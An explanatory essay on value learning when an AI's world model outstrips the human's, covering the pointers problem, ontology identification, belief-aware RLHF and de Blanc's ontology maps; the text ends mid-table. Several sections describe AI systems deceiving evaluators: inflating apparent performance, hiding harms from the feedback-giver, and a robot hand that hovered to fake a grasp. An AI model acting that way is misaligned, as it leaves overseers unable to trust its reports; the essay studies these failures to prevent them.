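# How a value learner can handle outcomes that the human's world model cannot express

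## Background: when the AI's world model is richer than the human's

A value learner is an AI system that infers what a person values from her behaviour or feedback, and acts on what it infers. Value learning exists as an approach because nobody knows how to write human values down directly. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) argues that goals simple enough to specify by hand leave out much of what people care about, and that a powerful system pursuing such a goal may find high-scoring outcomes that nobody wanted.

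A value learner would be useful largely because it could find plans that its designers never thought of. To find them, it has to model the world well, and in time perhaps better than the person it serves. An AI that can predict how a solvent affects lung tissue, or how a subsidy affects house prices twenty years later, will foresee outcomes that that person cannot observe, cannot assess or has no concept for. But everything it has learned about their values is expressed in their concepts, so it needs a reasonable way to handle outcomes that those concepts do not cover.

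### World models, utility and value learning

An agent's world model is what it uses to predict what will happen, and it includes the states the agent can tell apart. A meteorologist's model distinguishes dozens of kinds of weather system, while a child's may distinguish only wet days from dry ones. A model's ontology is the set of states, objects and features it uses to describe the world. A feature is a property that an outcome has to some degree and that may matter to the outcome's value, such as how clean a floor is or how much an operation hurts. Two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis usually share an ontology and differ over the facts. A richer AI model creates a different problem, because the AI draws distinctions that the person does not draw at all.

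People infer most of what their world models contain rather than observing it directly. For example, they infer a tree from the light that reaches their eyes. Quantities that an agent infers this way are called latent variables, and they include nearly everything people talk about, such as trees, cars, and other people's moods.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility weights those numbers by the probabilities in its world model and picks the action with the highest total. (When an AI collects value step by step, researchers usually speak of a reward function.) Most of the difficulty arises because the outcomes that a utility function takes as input are always expressed in some ontology.

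A value learner can get its evidence in several ways. In the simplest set-up that Soares considers, programmers rate outcomes and the system generalises from those ratings. In inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Ng and Russell in 2000, the AI watches somebody act and infers a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible. In learning from comparisons, a method familiar from chatbots, a person picks the better of two outcomes or answers, and the system fits a value function under which her picks are likely. An assistance game is a formal game in which a human and an AI share one reward function that only the human knows at the start, so the AI has a reason to watch her and ask her questions. Each of these methods needs some assumption about how a person's choices reflect her beliefs.

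### The pointers problem

In the best-known statement of this difficulty, *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is under way in an obscure country. The pictures don't show it, so he ranks that world equal to an otherwise similar one where nobody is being killed. In a few other worlds, the pictures include news footage of mass graves, and he ranks those worlds low. An AI that fits a value function to these rankings may well conclude that he objects to mass graves appearing in the news. It would then favour worlds where the killing stays hidden.

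Let Z be the latent variables in the person's model, u(Z) her utility, and o the pictures she sees. Her ranking reflects E[u(Z) | o], her estimate, under her own model, of how good the world is given the pictures. But she wants u(Z) itself to be high. The AI can raise the estimate by changing o and leaving Z alone, and a value learner that has learned only the estimate has no reason to prefer improving Z.

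It is hard to have the AI aim at u(Z) itself, because Z is part of her model and may not correspond to anything in the world. Suppose she wants ghosts to be happy, and not merely to believe that they are. An accurate model of the world contains no ghosts for the AI to please. Wentworth even calls talk of his values "actually being satisfied" a type error, the programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input. The latent variables in a person's model feel to that person like pointers to real things. The pointers problem is to work out which functions of which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to those latent variables, if any do, and to define "correspond" precisely enough for an AI to act on it.

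These problems would remain even if humans were perfectly rational. The person in Wentworth's analysis updates her beliefs correctly and always maximises expected utility, yet her behaviour still underdetermines her values. She may care about the happiness of people she will never meet or even think about, but since her choices do not affect those people, her choices reveal nothing about how much she cares. Describing the world in finer physical detail does not help much. People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They care about humans and trees, and about molecules only because humans and trees consist of them.

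Another repair is to have the person rank descriptions of the AI's possible actions instead of pictures. Her ranking then reflects E[u(Z) | a], her estimate of utility given action a. This prevents the trick with the pictures, but it works only if she can think through the consequences of each action, her model predicts them correctly, and her model can express the action at all. Wentworth's example of the last condition failing is a premodern thinker faced with the idea of genetic engineering.

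Neither of the two models available to the AI is adequate for planning. The human's model may predict badly, and the AI's own may not contain the inputs to her utility function. Wentworth considers this the main conceptual barrier to alignment, but his own discussion gives some reason to think that some human concepts would carry over to a very different model. The concept "tree", for example, matches a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. Ghosts are probably not typical of what people value. How many human concepts are like "tree" in this respect is partly an empirical question, and the pointers problem would be much less serious if nearly all the important ones were.

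### What the person lacks

"She cannot judge this outcome" can mean at least four things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The human may have a concept of some feature but be unable to observe it. Soares describes an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The AI can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon him somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on making the operator's life nicer. Either way, it reports that he is safe. If she trusts the reports, she will prefer the observations that follow from abandoning him, because her life is nicer and he seems just as safe. Her concept of safety is fine, and she would object if she could see him. Better instruments or honest reports would be enough here, though the AI may be the only one able to supply them.

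In other cases she has all the information but cannot do the computation. The clearest example is checking whether a long proof is correct. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, claiming progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, which had invalidated the argument of one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Mathematicians know what a valid proof is, but these manuscripts can be hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

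In mathematics, unlike most subjects, a computer can check every step of an argument if it is written in a programming language for proofs, such as Lean. About a third of the October results came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository in late November, gives about 42% of the main results. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but he expects errors in some, possibly serious ones, and worries about the majority that haven't been formalised. That backlog could shrink quickly. Quanta Magazine also reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and that by November the company said it could do the job in 30 hours.

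A computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but not whether the theorem proved is the one announced. The second question was the hard one for the five physicists who examined OpenAI's claim to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, rests on a consistent footing (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the thing constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed. They accepted the result, but said of the 1,147-page prose proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it (quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). A hostile blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, denies that the work solves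 even half of the official prize problem. OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, raised a similar question. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

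This is the pointers problem in one of the most exact subjects. The physicists could hand the computation to a machine, but not the job of saying what "Yang–Mills theory" refers to in roughly a million lines of code. Proofs are also a relatively easy case because Lean can check them, whereas no comparable tool can check whether a pension reform will leave people better off in forty years.

The problem is harder when the person has no concept for the feature at all. Soares cites an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who set a genetic algorithm the task of designing an oscillating circuit. On an abstract representation of the circuit board, with all the features that people thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced a self-contained oscillator. Running on real hardware, it used the motherboard's printed tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The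 experimenters had no representation of this possibility, even as an improbable one. This condition is called unawareness, and because of it, no amount of feedback about ordinary circuits would have revealed what they thought of the radio solution. They could at least understand the trick once they saw it, whereas the premodern thinker would first need to learn about cells and heredity, and those lessons might change his values.

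Finally, she may have a concept that no longer picks out one thing. Soares gives an example in which the AI's model changes. Programmers train a system to produce diamond, using labels that count carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then adopts a nuclear model of physics whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. If its value function still looks for atoms as basic objects, it finds no carbon in any outcome the new model describes, and it rates all those outcomes alike. The system's behaviour then depends on the tiny probability it still assigns to fundamental carbon atoms existing somewhere. Soares calls the task of finding the intended objects in the new model ontology identification. The obvious repair, defining carbon as whatever has six protons in its nucleus, is still ambiguous. Such nuclei can have six, seven or eight neutrons, and labels written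 by people who had never heard of neutrons do not settle whether all of them count.

Hardly anyone minds how the concept of a diamond is refined, but people do mind how the concept of death is. For most of history, heartbeat, breathing and brain activity stopped within minutes of one another, and "dead" meant that all three had stopped. Mechanical ventilators then made it possible for a body to have a beating heart and no working brain. Families and doctors had to decide which of these functions they had cared about, and measuring the heart more accurately would not have helped them. In the extreme case, a concept such as "ghost" doesn't refer to anything.

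An unmodelled outcome is one that the AI's model can describe but the human's model either cannot describe or can describe only by leaving out something that may matter. Missing and divided concepts produce unmodelled outcomes in the full sense. When the human just cannot observe or calculate a feature, her model can already represent it, and the task is to give her information about it that she has reason to trust.

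### A gap in her model or a gap in the AI's

Much of the writing on badly specified goals concerns the opposite problem, in which the human knows about a feature that the AI or its goal leaves out. Hibbard suggested in 2001 training a system to recognise happy faces, voices and body language, and then building an AI to bring about whatever that system recognises as happiness. Soares replies that the AI would manufacture vast numbers of cheap animatronic dolls. People can see what is wrong with that because they already distinguish a happy person from a smiling doll, but the goal omits this distinction. Soares quotes Stuart Russell, who makes the general point that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often push the rest to extreme values.

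That mechanism works just as well when the human has never heard of the missing variable. But while a person who sees the dolls can object and supply new labels, a person whose model lacks the feature sees nothing to object to, so the AI has to raise the issue first. Human oversight is therefore a much better safeguard against gaps in the AI's model than against gaps in the overseer's. If AIs' world models keep improving faster than humans', a growing share of the gaps will probably be in the overseer's model.

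A feature can also be in both models but missing from the evidence because nobody thought to mention it. Soares wants a value learner to notice such dimensions and ask about them, but warns that the system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and only ask whether happy people need brains long after the programmers have lost interest. A richer world model makes this problem worse because it contains an enormous number of distinctions that the person never drew, and nearly all of them are of no interest to her.

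### A floor, a spray and a residue

For example, a cleaning AI can clean a kitchen floor by spraying or scrubbing it. Spraying brings the floor to a cleanliness of 1.0 but leaves a chemical residue, while scrubbing brings it to 0.8 and leaves none. The owner's model of the floor includes only cleanliness, which she values at 1 per unit. The AI's model also includes the residue, whose value in the same units is w.

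| Action | Cleanliness | Residue | Value in her model | Value with the residue counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray | 1.0 | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 + w |
| Scrub | 0.8 | no | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In her model, spraying is worth 1.0 and scrubbing 0.8. Counting the residue adds w to the value of spraying, so spraying is still better only if w is above −0.2. That holds if the residue is an inert film (w = 0) or a mildly unpleasant one (w = −0.1). If the residue harms a toddler who crawls on the floor, w might be −1. Spraying would then be worth 0.0, and the AI would lose the 0.8 it could have had by scrubbing. The AI does not know w. It may know the residue's chemistry completely and still not know w, because w is a fact about value. It is debatable whether her existing values already determine w or whether she would have to decide.

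In the example, the owner has no concept of residue. Small changes turn it into the other cases. She might know about residues and dislike them but be unable to see this one, in which case a test strip would be enough. She might have the list of ingredients but be unable to work out whether the dose is safe. Or she might have meant two things by "clean", free of dirt and free of foreign substances, and never had to separate them because she had only ever scrubbed. Then the sprayed floor is the cleaner of the two floors in the first sense and the dirtier in the second, and the figure of 1.0 in the table is already based on one of these senses.

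## What human feedback reveals and what it leaves open

Suppose an engineer who has never heard of quantum mechanics designs an electronic switch with an insulating layer one nanometre thick. She calculates that no current can get through, but electrons tunnel through a layer that thin, so the switch leaks. If a value learner knows quantum mechanics and assumes that she does too, its simplest explanation for her design is that she wanted the switch to leak.

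Everyday ignorance leads to the same error. Someone who never logs in to an old account may have forgotten the password, but a learner that assumes she remembers it will conclude that she doesn't want what the account holds. Standard inverse reinforcement learning is prone to this mistake because it assumes that the learner and the person represent the world with the same set of states. If the learner assumes she knows everything it knows, it can explain her odd choices only as odd tastes or slips.

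### Ignorance read as preference

In the kitchen example, a learner can make this mistake with great confidence. Suppose the owner compares many pairs of floors, one sprayed and one scrubbed, and picks the one she prefers each time. Researchers commonly assume that people choose with some noise, but more reliably when the difference is large. Under the usual formula, Boltzmann rationality, she picks the sprayed floor with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much better she thinks it is and β is how consistent she is. Her model doesn't include residue, so d is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. If β is 5, she picks the sprayed floor 73% of the time.

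A learner that assumes she considered the residue will treat this 73% as a measurement of (1.0 + w) − 0.8. It sets that equal to 0.2 and gets w = 0, so it concludes that she is indifferent to the residue. A thousand more comparisons would make it more confident that w = 0, even if the residue harms her toddler and w is really −1.

Random noise cannot explain why the human picks the worse floor 73% of the time. If she knew about the residue and w were −1, she would pick the sprayed floor about 2% of the time at the same β, and more noise would raise that figure towards 50% but never above it. She picks it more often than that because her mistake always favours the sprayed floor. To explain this, the learner needs a model of her beliefs about the floor, and once it has one, it no longer needs to assume that she shares its ontology.

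Wrong assumptions about how people plan do similar damage. A person might have nine days to finish a tedious report, with a reward that shrinks slightly each day she delays. If she were perfectly rational, she would start on the first day if she thought the reward worth the tedium, and otherwise never start. So a learner that assumes rationality plus a little noise becomes more confident with each day of delay that she doesn't care about the report, but she writes it on the last day. A learner that also considered that she might give too much weight to the present would have stayed unsure, since the delay fits either explanation.

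Predicting someone's behaviour well is also weak evidence of understanding her values. If she does dull work for 99 days for the sake of something that happens on day 100, the theory that she enjoys dull work correctly predicts her behaviour on 99 of the 100 days.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied the case where the human knows what matters but cannot see all of it. They analysed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a system learns a reward function from people's judgements and then learns to act in ways that score highly on it. As with Wentworth's pictures, the evaluator's feedback reflects how good she expects things to be, given what she has observed of the AI's behaviour, but ordinary RLHF treats that feedback as a judgement of what actually happened.

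The paper defines two ways for this to go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the AI makes its performance look better than it is. The sprayed floor is an example if w is −1, since the owner rates it 1.0 and it is worth 0.0. In overjustification, the AI gives up real value to make a good impression. Suppose the spray has run out and the AI scrubs the floor while the owner is away. The result is worth 0.8, but she suspects that the AI skipped the corners and rates the job 0.4. Stopping to photograph every corner lowers the true value to 0.7 because of the delay but raises her rating to 0.7, so training on her ratings favours taking the photographs.

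Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RLHF must produce at least one of the two. Suppose a policy (a rule for choosing actions) gets the best possible ratings but is not truly the best. Its ratings are at least as high as the best policy's and its real value is lower, so the average gap between its rating and its value must be larger. That gap equals the average amount by which the human overestimates the AI minus the average amount by which she underestimates it. She must therefore overestimate this policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both.

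If the learner knows what the human can and cannot see, it can account for those limits when interpreting her feedback. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with a robot hand trained from human feedback to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the evaluators approved. A learner that assumes they approved of what the hand actually did will reward hovering. But if it knows that the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball, it can attribute their approval to holding the ball and give no reward for hovering.

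The evaluators in this case had the concept of grasping and had seen real grasps. Lang and Forré also describe when this kind of correction fails and by how much, which makes their paper useful for richer world models.

### Features, beliefs and scores

Lang and Forré build their model from a list of features. An ontology, in their narrower technical sense, is a function λ that gives the strength of every feature actually present in a course of events. A second function, ε, gives the strengths that the evaluator believes are present when she sees an observation. A reward object r specifies how much one unit of each feature is worth. The true value of an outcome x is then λ(x)·r, the sum of each feature's strength times its worth. She gives an observation o the score ε(o)·r. The same r appears in both formulas because the model assumes that her mistakes are about what happened and that she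 applies her real values to what she believes.

Human values that are linear in the features can still be complex, because the features themselves can be as complicated as necessary. If residue matters only when a toddler is around, "residue with a toddler present" can be a feature. The model also includes a set of valid reward objects, which lets a designer build in what she already knows, such as that two chemically identical residues must be worth the same.

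The earlier model of partial observation fits into this scheme. The features are the possible states of the environment, λ counts how often a course of events passes through each state (with later visits counting for less), and ε gives the counts that the evaluator expects. In the general version, she need not assign probabilities to the outcomes in the AI's model. Her beliefs only need to amount to some list of feature strengths, even one that no real course of events could produce.

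With cleanliness and residue as the two features, the kitchen looks like this. Her reward object is (1, w).

| Floor | Actual features | Features she believes in | Her score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprayed | (1.0, 1) | (1.0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 + w |
| Scrubbed | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Suppose the learner has enough feedback to know her scores exactly. It can work out that cleanliness is worth 1 per unit, but it learns nothing about w. That is already better than the learner that concluded w = 0, which had the same data but a less accurate model of her beliefs.

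### What the feedback cannot detect

More generally, if two valid reward objects both fit all the feedback, they produce the same scores, so their difference d satisfies ε(o)·d = 0 for every observation o. A learner that settles on the wrong one will misjudge an outcome x by λ(x)·d. Lang and Forré call the set of all such possible misjudgements the ambiguity. Applying the true feature strengths λ to every valid reward object that would add nothing to any of the human's scores gives this set.

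In the kitchen, the undetectable reward objects are those of the form (0, t), which change the worth of residue by t and leave the worth of cleanliness unchanged. Applying λ changes the value of the sprayed floor by t and doesn't change the value of the scrubbed floor. Since t can be any real number, the feedback fixes the value of scrubbing at 0.8 but leaves the value of spraying undetermined, so it doesn't settle which is better.

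Some gaps in the learner's knowledge of r are harmless. If foam and lemon scent always come together in the same proportion, both in her beliefs and in reality, the feedback cannot show which of them she likes. The learner doesn't need to know, because no outcome has one without the other. Applying λ removes such differences in r, so the ambiguity contains only uncertainty that affects the value of some outcome.

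Lang and Forré call the belief model complete when the ambiguity is zero. The learner can then recover the true value of every outcome from the feedback, including outcomes that the evaluator misjudges. If every reward object is valid and there are finitely many features, the belief model is complete exactly when each outcome's actual feature list is a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator has believed in while giving feedback.

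To see that this is enough, suppose that λ(x) = c₁ε(o₁) + c₂ε(o₂) + … for some observations and weights. Multiplying both sides by r shows that the true value of x is c₁ times her score for o₁, plus c₂ times her score for o₂, and so on, and the learner has all of these scores. Conversely, suppose that no weighted sum of her beliefs equals λ(x). Then λ(x) has a nonzero part n that is perpendicular to all of them. Adding a multiple of n to r changes none of her scores, because n·ε(o) is zero for every o, but it can change the value of x by any amount, depending on the multiple. The feedback therefore does not constrain the value of x.

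This all-or-nothing result comes from allowing every reward object. A designer who could rule some out in advance, such as those that value any cleaning residue above a child's life, would at least have bounds.

### One more observation

Lang and Forré give an example in which the evaluator never sees a flaw in the AI's behaviour, and a single extra observation removes the ambiguity. In the kitchen example, that observation could be a strip of glass coated with the residue. The owner looks at the strip, understands what it is, and rates it. She believes its features are (0, 1), so her score is w. The sprayed floor's true features, (1.0, 1), are the sum of the features she believed the floor had and those she believes the strip has, so the floor's true value is 1.0 + w. The AI should spray if w is above −0.2 and scrub if it is below.

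The learner can infer w, the weight on residue, from an observation that also involves cleanliness. Suppose she sees a tile that she correctly takes to have cleanliness 0.5 and half a unit of residue, and she scores it 0. Then 0.5 + 0.5w = 0, so w = −1. She doesn't have to look at the sprayed floor again or correct her old ratings of it.

She also doesn't always have to learn about the residue. If it matters only because it poisons toddlers, the relevant feature is harm to a child, and she has probably expressed a view on that many times, for instance by putting the drain cleaner on a high shelf. Her existing feedback would then already determine the value of the sprayed floor. This is the most hopeful case for handling unmodelled outcomes, because an outcome that is new to her may consist entirely of things she has judged before. But the AI has to describe the residue by what it does to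 the child. If its feature list includes only the residue's chemical composition, her feedback about drain cleaner will not help it value the floor.

The strip can also mislead the learner. Suppose she sees a faint film on the glass, doesn't know it is toxic, and gives it −0.1 for looking dull. She has judged only the film, which is a separate feature from the harm. If the learner's belief model wrongly represents her as understanding the danger, the learner will conclude that the danger bothers her very little. Showing a person something makes her feedback more informative only to the extent that she understands what she sees, and the learner has to know how much she understands.

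Small errors in this knowledge can have serious consequences. Suppose she notices a fraction p of the residue, so her score for the sprayed floor is 1.0 + pw, and that score is 0.9. If she notices all of the residue, w is −0.1 and spraying is worth 0.9. If she notices a tenth of it, w is −1 and spraying is worth 0.0. The feedback determines the product pw, but not how to divide it between her beliefs (p) and her values (w). The learner must get p from other evidence, such as what was in view, how good her eyesight is, or her answer when someone asks whether there is anything on the floor.

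Even an exact belief model gives weak results when her beliefs barely involve a feature. If the only residue she ever sees is a hundredth of a unit, a w of −1 lowers her score by 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in measuring the score becomes an error of a whole unit in w. *Mathematical developments in abstract information theory and safe reward learning*, the doctoral thesis that includes the work on belief models, shows more generally that a learned reward model can have low error on its training data and still lead to a large loss, because optimising against it produces behaviour unlike the behaviour it was trained on. Completeness means that the information is available in principle, but a learner may not be able to extract it from a realistic number of ratings.

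### The feature that nobody put on the list

If residue is taken off the list, cleanliness is the only feature, and the owner correctly believes that it is 1.0 for the sprayed floor and 0.8 for the scrubbed one. Only the zero reward object goes undetected, so the ambiguity is zero and the model counts as complete. The learner infers that cleanliness is worth 1 per unit and that spraying is worth exactly 1.0, so it sprays.

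This is worse than the case where w was free. A learner that knows it doesn't know w can scrub, which is worth 0.8 whatever w is, or it can show her the coated strip. A learner with residue missing from its list has no reason to do either, because it isn't uncertain about anything.

More feedback of the same kind will not expose the problem. Her ratings depend only on cleanliness, so the one-feature model predicts them perfectly. It would do just as well on new ratings, which is the standard test in machine learning. But it is a bad model of what she would want if she knew about the residue, and her ratings contain no evidence about that.

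An AI's world model can contain residue even when the list of features over which it defines value does not. A designer who writes that list by hand will use human concepts, and she may share the owner's blind spot. A system that learns the list by predicting feedback will tend to drop residue because it doesn't help with the prediction. Even a learner that keeps residue on the list can set w to zero, since many training methods keep weights small unless the data require large ones. The learner preserves the uncertainty only if it keeps track of all the reward objects that fit the feedback, or at least a good sample of them.

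Putting everything in the AI's world model on the list prevents this kind of false confidence, but it also adds many uncertainties that feedback can't resolve. If the list has a million features and the evaluator's beliefs span only ten thousand independent combinations of them, at least 990,000 independent directions in the space of reward objects don't affect her feedback. Some will be harmless, like foam and lemon scent, but many won't be, and a cautious AI could then find something uncertain about nearly every action, including scrubbing. It needs some way to tell that the toxicity of the residue probably matters and its exact refractive index probably doesn't, which it can't learn from her ratings of clean floors.

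### Belief models that are only roughly right

Nobody will ever write down a person's exact features and beliefs. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a learner can infer the person's values correctly from a different model of that person. Their answer is a relation they call covering. One belief model covers another if, for every valid reward object in the second, the first has a valid reward object that gives the same true values to all outcomes and the same scores to all observations. The covering model can use different features from the person's, as long as it can reproduce the person's values and feedback at the same time.

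A model is sufficient for learning the human's values if it is complete and covers the true model. Because it covers the true model, it contains a reward object r* that reproduces both her scores and her real values. The learner may find a different reward object, r̂, that also fits the scores. The difference between r̂ and r* then adds nothing to any score, and because the model is complete, it adds nothing to any outcome's value. So r̂ gives the correct values even though the learner has not identified which features she uses.

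The one-feature model of the kitchen shows why the theorem needs both conditions. It is complete, but it doesn't cover the true model when w is −1. In that case the sprayed floor has a true value of 0.0 and her score for it is 1.0, while the one-feature model makes the two equal whatever value it gives to cleanliness. Someone who has only the model can check completeness with linear algebra, but whether it covers the true model depends on facts about the person and the world that may not be in the model. Adding features makes it easier to cover the true model but makes completeness harder to achieve.

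Lang and Forré show that one model covers another if a suitable linear ontology translation connects them. This is a table of weights, Ψ, that turns the first model's features into the second's. A learner might track crumbs and grease separately, for instance, while the owner thinks only of dirt. If dirt in her sense is always half the crumbs plus half the grease, Ψ contains those two halves. The same weights must work for what is on the floor and for what she believes is on it. Given such a Ψ, whatever she values per unit of dirt translates into half as much per unit of crumbs and half as much per unit of grease, and both true values and scores come out unchanged. The learner doesn't have to know Ψ. It is enough that a suitable one exists, and that translated reward objects are valid in the learner's model. (An ontology map does a related job for states and possible worlds, and may have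 to be much less tidy than a table of weights.)

### Using a foundation model to stand in for the evaluator

Foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data, might supply a feature list rich enough to cover a person's. Such a network turns each input into a long list of numbers, and there is some hope that human concepts correspond to weighted sums of them. Lang and Forré propose adapting a foundation model so that its internal numbers represent what the evaluator believes when she sees an observation. The learner fits a weighted sum of these numbers to her feedback, then applies the same weights to the numbers that represent what really happened.

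In the kitchen example, the adapted network would represent the sprayed floor as the owner does, only as clean. The unadapted network, which has access to the product's chemistry, would also represent the poison within a toddler's reach. If the owner's reactions to drain cleaner have already taught the learner how bad that is, it will assign the sprayed floor a lower value, even if the owner doesn't know the floor is poisonous.

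The proposal requires an imitation that leaves out what the owner doesn't know. If the imitation represents the residue when she is unaware of it, the learner will repeat the original error and infer from her high rating that she doesn't care about the poison. The adaptation also has to change what the network represents without changing what each number means. If the number that stood for toxicity before adaptation stands partly for shininess afterwards, weights fitted to one version will be wrong for the other. The network may also lack concepts for some dangers, which would leave the same kind of gap as in the one-feature model.

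Lang and Forré describe the proposal as "preliminary" in the abstract of the revised version, published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2025. Their contribution is theoretical, and they call for empirical tests.

Some experimental work addresses related questions. Lang and colleagues supported their analysis of partial observation, and some possible remedies, with experiments. In another early approach, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for turning comparisons into scores, to account for what annotators know and how well they can judge. This approach would fit into existing training methods, but it is less ambitious than a full model of what each annotator believes happened.

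Research with human participants supports the premise that beliefs shape feedback. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) report that people's beliefs about an AI agent's capabilities changed which of its behaviours they said they preferred. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) criticise current methods for assuming that the person giving feedback shares the learner's model of how actions lead to results, when people's models are often wrong and their feedback reflects this. Such findings make it harder to defend a learner that ignores beliefs, but they don't show that a learner can model beliefs accurately enough to recover somebody's values, as the foundation-model proposal requires.

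Researchers could directly test whether a belief model helps when people merely cannot see part of an outcome. They could hide part of each outcome from a group of evaluators, infer the evaluators' values from their feedback with and without the belief model, and then reveal everything to see which version better predicts their informed judgements. If the evaluators have no concept of a feature, revealing it is not enough. Someone would first have to teach them the concept, which might change the values being measured.

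## Translating the AI's model into the human's

Suppose a value learner gets past these difficulties and works out which states the owner's model contains, how much she values each of them, and how she turns beliefs and values into actions. It still has to plan, but its own predictions are about states that her utility function doesn't accept as input.

### Three ways to plan

The AI could imitate the human by working out what she would do in its place and doing that. This requires no translation because the AI never evaluates outcomes. It will rarely cause anything stranger than she would have, but it will copy her mistakes. In the kitchen example with β = 5, an AI that imitates her faithfully sprays the floor 73% of the time.

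Alternatively, the AI can search for the plan π that maximizes E_H[U_H | π], where U_H is the human's utility function and E_H is the expectation under her own model. This uses the AI's skill at search. A person may be unable to find settings for a thousand switches that satisfy a long list of conditions, but her model will rate a correct solution highly once the AI finds one.

But this approach doesn't use the AI's better predictions. If the human's model implies that a nanotechnological device does nothing, the AI won't use one to cure a disease, and it won't avoid one that causes a disease either. An AI that served an eighteenth-century doctor in this way would schedule bloodletting according to the doctor's theory, even if its own model predicted that the treatment would harm the patient. Searching through more plans can make the outcome worse, because the plans that the human's model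 rates highest will tend to include those it overrates most.

To use its own predictions, the AI needs an ontology map, φ, which assigns to each state x in its model a probability distribution over the states in hers. It then gives x the value

U_AI(x) = E[U_H(φ(x))],

which is the average of her utilities for the states that might represent x, weighted by their probabilities. (Here x can also be a whole history of the world.) If bloodletting will kill the patient, the AI foresees the death, φ translates it into the doctor's concept "dead", and the plan scores badly even though the doctor expected a recovery.

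A person and an AI can share observations even where they share no concepts. One possible compromise between the map and her own ratings is therefore for the AI to predict what she would see and use her model to rate the plan from that. This would avoid translating the AI's internal states, but the rating would depend only on what she would see, so Wentworth's hidden genocide would again be rated well.

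Whatever φ is, U_AI is an average of her utilities, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them or higher than the highest. If her model contains only floors, worth from 0 when filthy to 1 when spotless, no φ can give the sprayed floor the utility of −2.0 that it has when w is −3. Most people can conceive of very bad things, so in practice this limit may matter more at the top of the scale, where an outcome better than any she has imagined can't be rated above the best of those.

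### De Blanc's procedure

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes one way to find φ automatically. De Blanc considers a single agent that replaces its old model, O₀, with a more accurate one, O₁, and has to transfer its utility function to the new model. He calls this an ontological crisis. The procedure can also be applied with the human's model as O₀ and the AI's as O₁.

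Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action x, and the model moves from its current state to a new one with probabilities given by that action's matrix, Tˣ. The agent then receives an observation, whose probabilities depend on the new state and are given by a matrix A.

The search for a map uses only these matrices from the two models, not the utility function or the names of the states. De Blanc wants the map to depend only on structure, so that it matches the models state for state if they have the same structure, and comes close to doing so if their structures are nearly the same.

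The procedure looks for a translation φ from new states to old ones and a translation φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, though φ⁻¹ need not be a true inverse. If the translations are good, either model can be used in place of the other. For example, if we translate the current state into the old model, take an action there and translate the result back, the answer should match the new model's own prediction. The models should also agree about what the agent will observe.

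De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q). It is zero when the approximation Q equals P, and it grows as Q gives less probability to things that are likely under P. The procedure picks φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where each D adds up the divergences of the matrices' columns. (His printed formula has an extra translation in the two observation terms, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. His description in words gives the terms as above.) Composing the old utility function with φ then gives the new one.

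De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Standing at the right end is worth 1, and standing anywhere else is worth 0. Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five squares. His program started from random translations and improved them in small steps, and the best of ten runs gave the map below. The last column shows the result of applying the same map to a different goal, in which the four old squares are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

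| New square | Old square it maps to | Value, original goal | Value, graded goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
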